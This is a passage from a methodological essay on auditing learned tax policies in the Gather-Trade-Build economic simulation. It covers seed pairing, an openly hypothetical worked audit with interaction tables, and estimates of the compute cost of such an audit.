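Pairing does not help if the outcomes are uncorrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if they are negatively correlated. With equal variances and a correlation of −0.5, the paired estimate has 50% more variance than the independent one. Pairing also helps little if much of the randomness does not depend on the seed, or if the same seed controls different events in the two runs.

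The last problem is likely in tests for artifacts. An economy with 40 agents uses more random numbers per step than one with four, so the same seed soon produces different wood growth and different trades. Separate random-number generators for the map, the agents' choices and the network weights can reduce this problem. Even then, the correlation may be much lower than in TaxAI, where the two economies differed in only one policy instrument.

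To measure how a gain changes, researchers should use each seed to run the planner and the baseline in both the original and the changed economy. Zheng and colleagues used a two-sample t test, which treats all runs as independent. If the planner and baselines shared seeds, a paired analysis of the existing results might narrow the confidence intervals.

### A worked audit

Published studies contain parts of an audit. Zheng and colleagues retrained their planner in six scenarios, and Gasztowtt and colleagues removed the planner's observations. Neither group varied the horizon, tax brackets, population, map and agents' training separately to measure how much of the gain remained, so all the results in this example are invented.

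A learned policy beats the Saez tax by 12% in the original four-agent economy. The experimenter makes five changes:

- The horizon becomes 2,000 steps, with the same length of tax year.
- Every bracket cutoff moves by 10 coins, in both directions, and the experimenter averages the two results.
- Ten connected copies of the economy replace the original, giving 40 agents.
- New maps replace the original, with the same amounts of wood and stone.
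- The agents get 300 million steps to adapt to each policy instead of the usual 100 million.

The experimenter starts with frozen tests and retunes the Saez tax each time. The table's diagonal gives the percentage gain after one change, and the other entries give it after two changes together.

| | Horizon | Brackets | Population | Map | Agents' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
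| Brackets | | 11.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Population | | | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Map | | | | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Agents' training | | | | | 11.5 |

Adding the five separate losses overstates how much of the gain is an artifact, because the total of 11.5 points, almost the entire gain, counts some losses twice. Changing the population reduces the gain by 4 points and changing the map reduces it by 4.5, but changing both reduces it by 6 instead of 8.5. The overlap of 2.5 points could arise if both changes break the same link, such as the best builder's dependence on two particular gatherers.

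Three other pairs overlap by 0.5 points each: horizon and map, brackets and population, and brackets and map. Subtracting all the overlaps gives a predicted total loss of 11.5 − 4 = 7.5 points. The experimenter then makes all five changes at once and measures a gain of 4.5%, as predicted. A different result would have meant that three or more changes interact.

To divide the loss among the five settings, the experimenter splits each overlap equally between the two settings involved.

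| Setting | Loss when changed alone | Share of the combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Brackets | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Population | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Map | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| Agents' training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 11.5 | 7.5 |

These shares are less certain than they look. If each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, each overlap has a standard error of 1 point, because it combines four gains. The overlaps of 0.5 could easily be noise. Even the overlap of 2.5 is only moderately strong evidence. With ten pairs, the chance of at least one overlap that large by luck is roughly 12%.

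Next, the experimenter retrains the planner with all five changes in place, and the gain rises from 4.5% to 6%. Of the original 12 points, the old policy keeps 4.5 in the changed economy. Retraining recovers another 1.5, which suggests that the old rates were partly fitted to the original economy. The remaining 6 points disappear in both tests.

The experimenter still has to find the cause of the 4.5 points that survive before treating them as a policy insight. If the suspected cause is trade between builders and gatherers, the experimenter can fix the prices and quantities traded at their levels under the Saez tax and measure the gain again. A fall from 4.5% to 1% would support that explanation. If the gain stayed at 4.5%, the tax would be working in some other way, perhaps through simple redistribution.

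### What the audit would cost

The frozen tests cover 17 versions of the economy: the original, five with one change, ten with two changes and one with all five. Each version needs ten runs for each of the learned policy, the US-style tax and the Saez tax. The search for the best elasticity adds 21 runs, with three seeds for each of seven candidates, for a total of 51 per version.

Retraining adds five versions, one for each change to the economy itself and one for all the changes together. These runs use the original schedule of 1.05 billion steps. For simplicity, the estimate counts both directions of the bracket change as one version.

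| Part of the audit | Runs | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen tests, usual adaptation | 561 | 100 million | 56 billion |
| Frozen tests, longer adaptation | 306 | 300 million | 92 billion |
| Retrained tests | 255 | 1.05 billion | 268 billion |
| Total | 1,122 | | 416 billion |

The total equals about 400 full training runs. If each took three days on the original software, the audit would take more than three years on one machine. Newer simulators make it far more practical. Montagnani and colleagues completed 110 training runs of their business-cycle model in about two hours. Their program processed up to 10 million agent-steps per second on one graphics processor. At that peak speed, 416 billion steps with four agents would take about 46 hours.

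This figure is optimistic, because Gather-Trade-Build has a map and a market that the business-cycle model lacks. If it ran ten times slower, the audit would need about 460 hours of processor time. Gasztowtt and colleagues spent roughly $4,000 on about 2,500 hours for their whole project, so 460 hours at the same rate would cost about $740. The 40-agent versions could multiply that cost several times, unless the experimenter shortens those runs to account for the extra experience each step provides.

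Faster software can also change the result under study. Montagnani and colleagues' program runs fastest when it simulates about 10,000 agents at once, or 2,500 parallel copies of a four-agent economy, while the AI Economist trained on 30 copies. Learning from so many copies changes how the planner and agents adapt to each other, so the experimenter should first reproduce the original gain on the new software.

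An experimenter with a smaller budget can begin with the five single changes and the version that combines them all. Those six versions and the original need 357 frozen runs, or about 56 billion steps. If the losses from the single changes add up to the combined loss, testing pairs of changes is unlikely to add much. Otherwise, the experimenter can first test pairs of the changes with the largest individual losses.
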